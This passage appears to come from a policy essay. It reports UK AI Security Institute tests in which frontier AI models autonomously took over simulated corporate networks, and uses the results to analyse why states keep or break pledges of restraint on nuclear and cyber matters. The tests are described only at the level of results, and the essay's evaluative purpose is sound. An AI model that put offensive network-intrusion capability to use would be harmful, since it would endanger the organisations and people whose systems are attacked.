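Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, show how quickly AI systems improved at attacking networks. The institute built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed an average of 16 steps, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network was small and weakly defended, nobody was trying to stop the model, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms.

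The AI Security Institute then built harder networks. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network that security specialists have reviewed, with no deliberately planted weaknesses. In results published on 1 December, two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The institute calls this a "rapid advance" since April. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that one of the models needed just over five hours and that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

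The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with these models. The results show that a state with such a model could attempt many more intrusions without training many more hackers. They don't show that either model could take over a well-guarded ministry, because there were again no active defenders and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

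The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals much. In the condition above, a round of cheating would then take less effort and succeed more often. If k fell from 0.1 to 0.02 and λ rose from 0.3 to 0.9, a hidden limit would hold only if the advantage were below about 0.02, compared with 0.35 before. A state might then break a promise for secrets that weren't worth the trouble before.

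AI also helps defenders. Martin reports that software makers issued security patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, and that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks by late September. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that month that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. This seems plausible, since a hospital that lets a program change its live systems risks shutting down its own wards, and an attacker doesn't care about that risk. The NCSC's November report of more attacks is consistent with Chismon's warning, although two months is too short a period to show that attackers will keep the advantage.

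### How much the gain explains

When verification can't help, states seem willing to promise restraint if they expect to gain little from cheating, but unwilling or unable to keep it if they gain a lot. American leaders have twice treated nuclear decisions and cyber operations differently on the same occasion. Biden agreed with Xi on nuclear decisions while complaining about cyberattacks. In the interview about human involvement in military decisions, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

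But the two uses also differ in how many actors are involved. Nine states have nuclear weapons, while almost any state can carry out cyber operations, and so can criminals. Scharre and Lamberth find that limits are easier when fewer countries have to join. The number of countries can't be the whole explanation, however, because the 2015 pledge on commercial espionage involved the same two countries as the Lima statement and still weakened over time.

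The effect of stigma is harder to separate from the effect of the gain. A leader who let a machine launch nuclear weapons would horrify people at home and abroad, whereas most governments regard spying as normal. Nuclear automation in the 1980s provides a partial check, because nuclear weapons carried a heavy stigma then too. When Soviet leaders feared a disarming attack, they automated far more of the launch process than they otherwise might have, which suggests that the gain matters. But they still kept people at the last step, and either stigma or fear of an accident could explain that.

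States may also be keeping the nuclear pledge less faithfully than it appears. Victims of cyberattacks sometimes discover them and complain, but if a government secretly gave a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons, there would be no victim to complain until the machine used that power. The evidence is therefore stronger about which promises states are willing to make than about which ones they keep.
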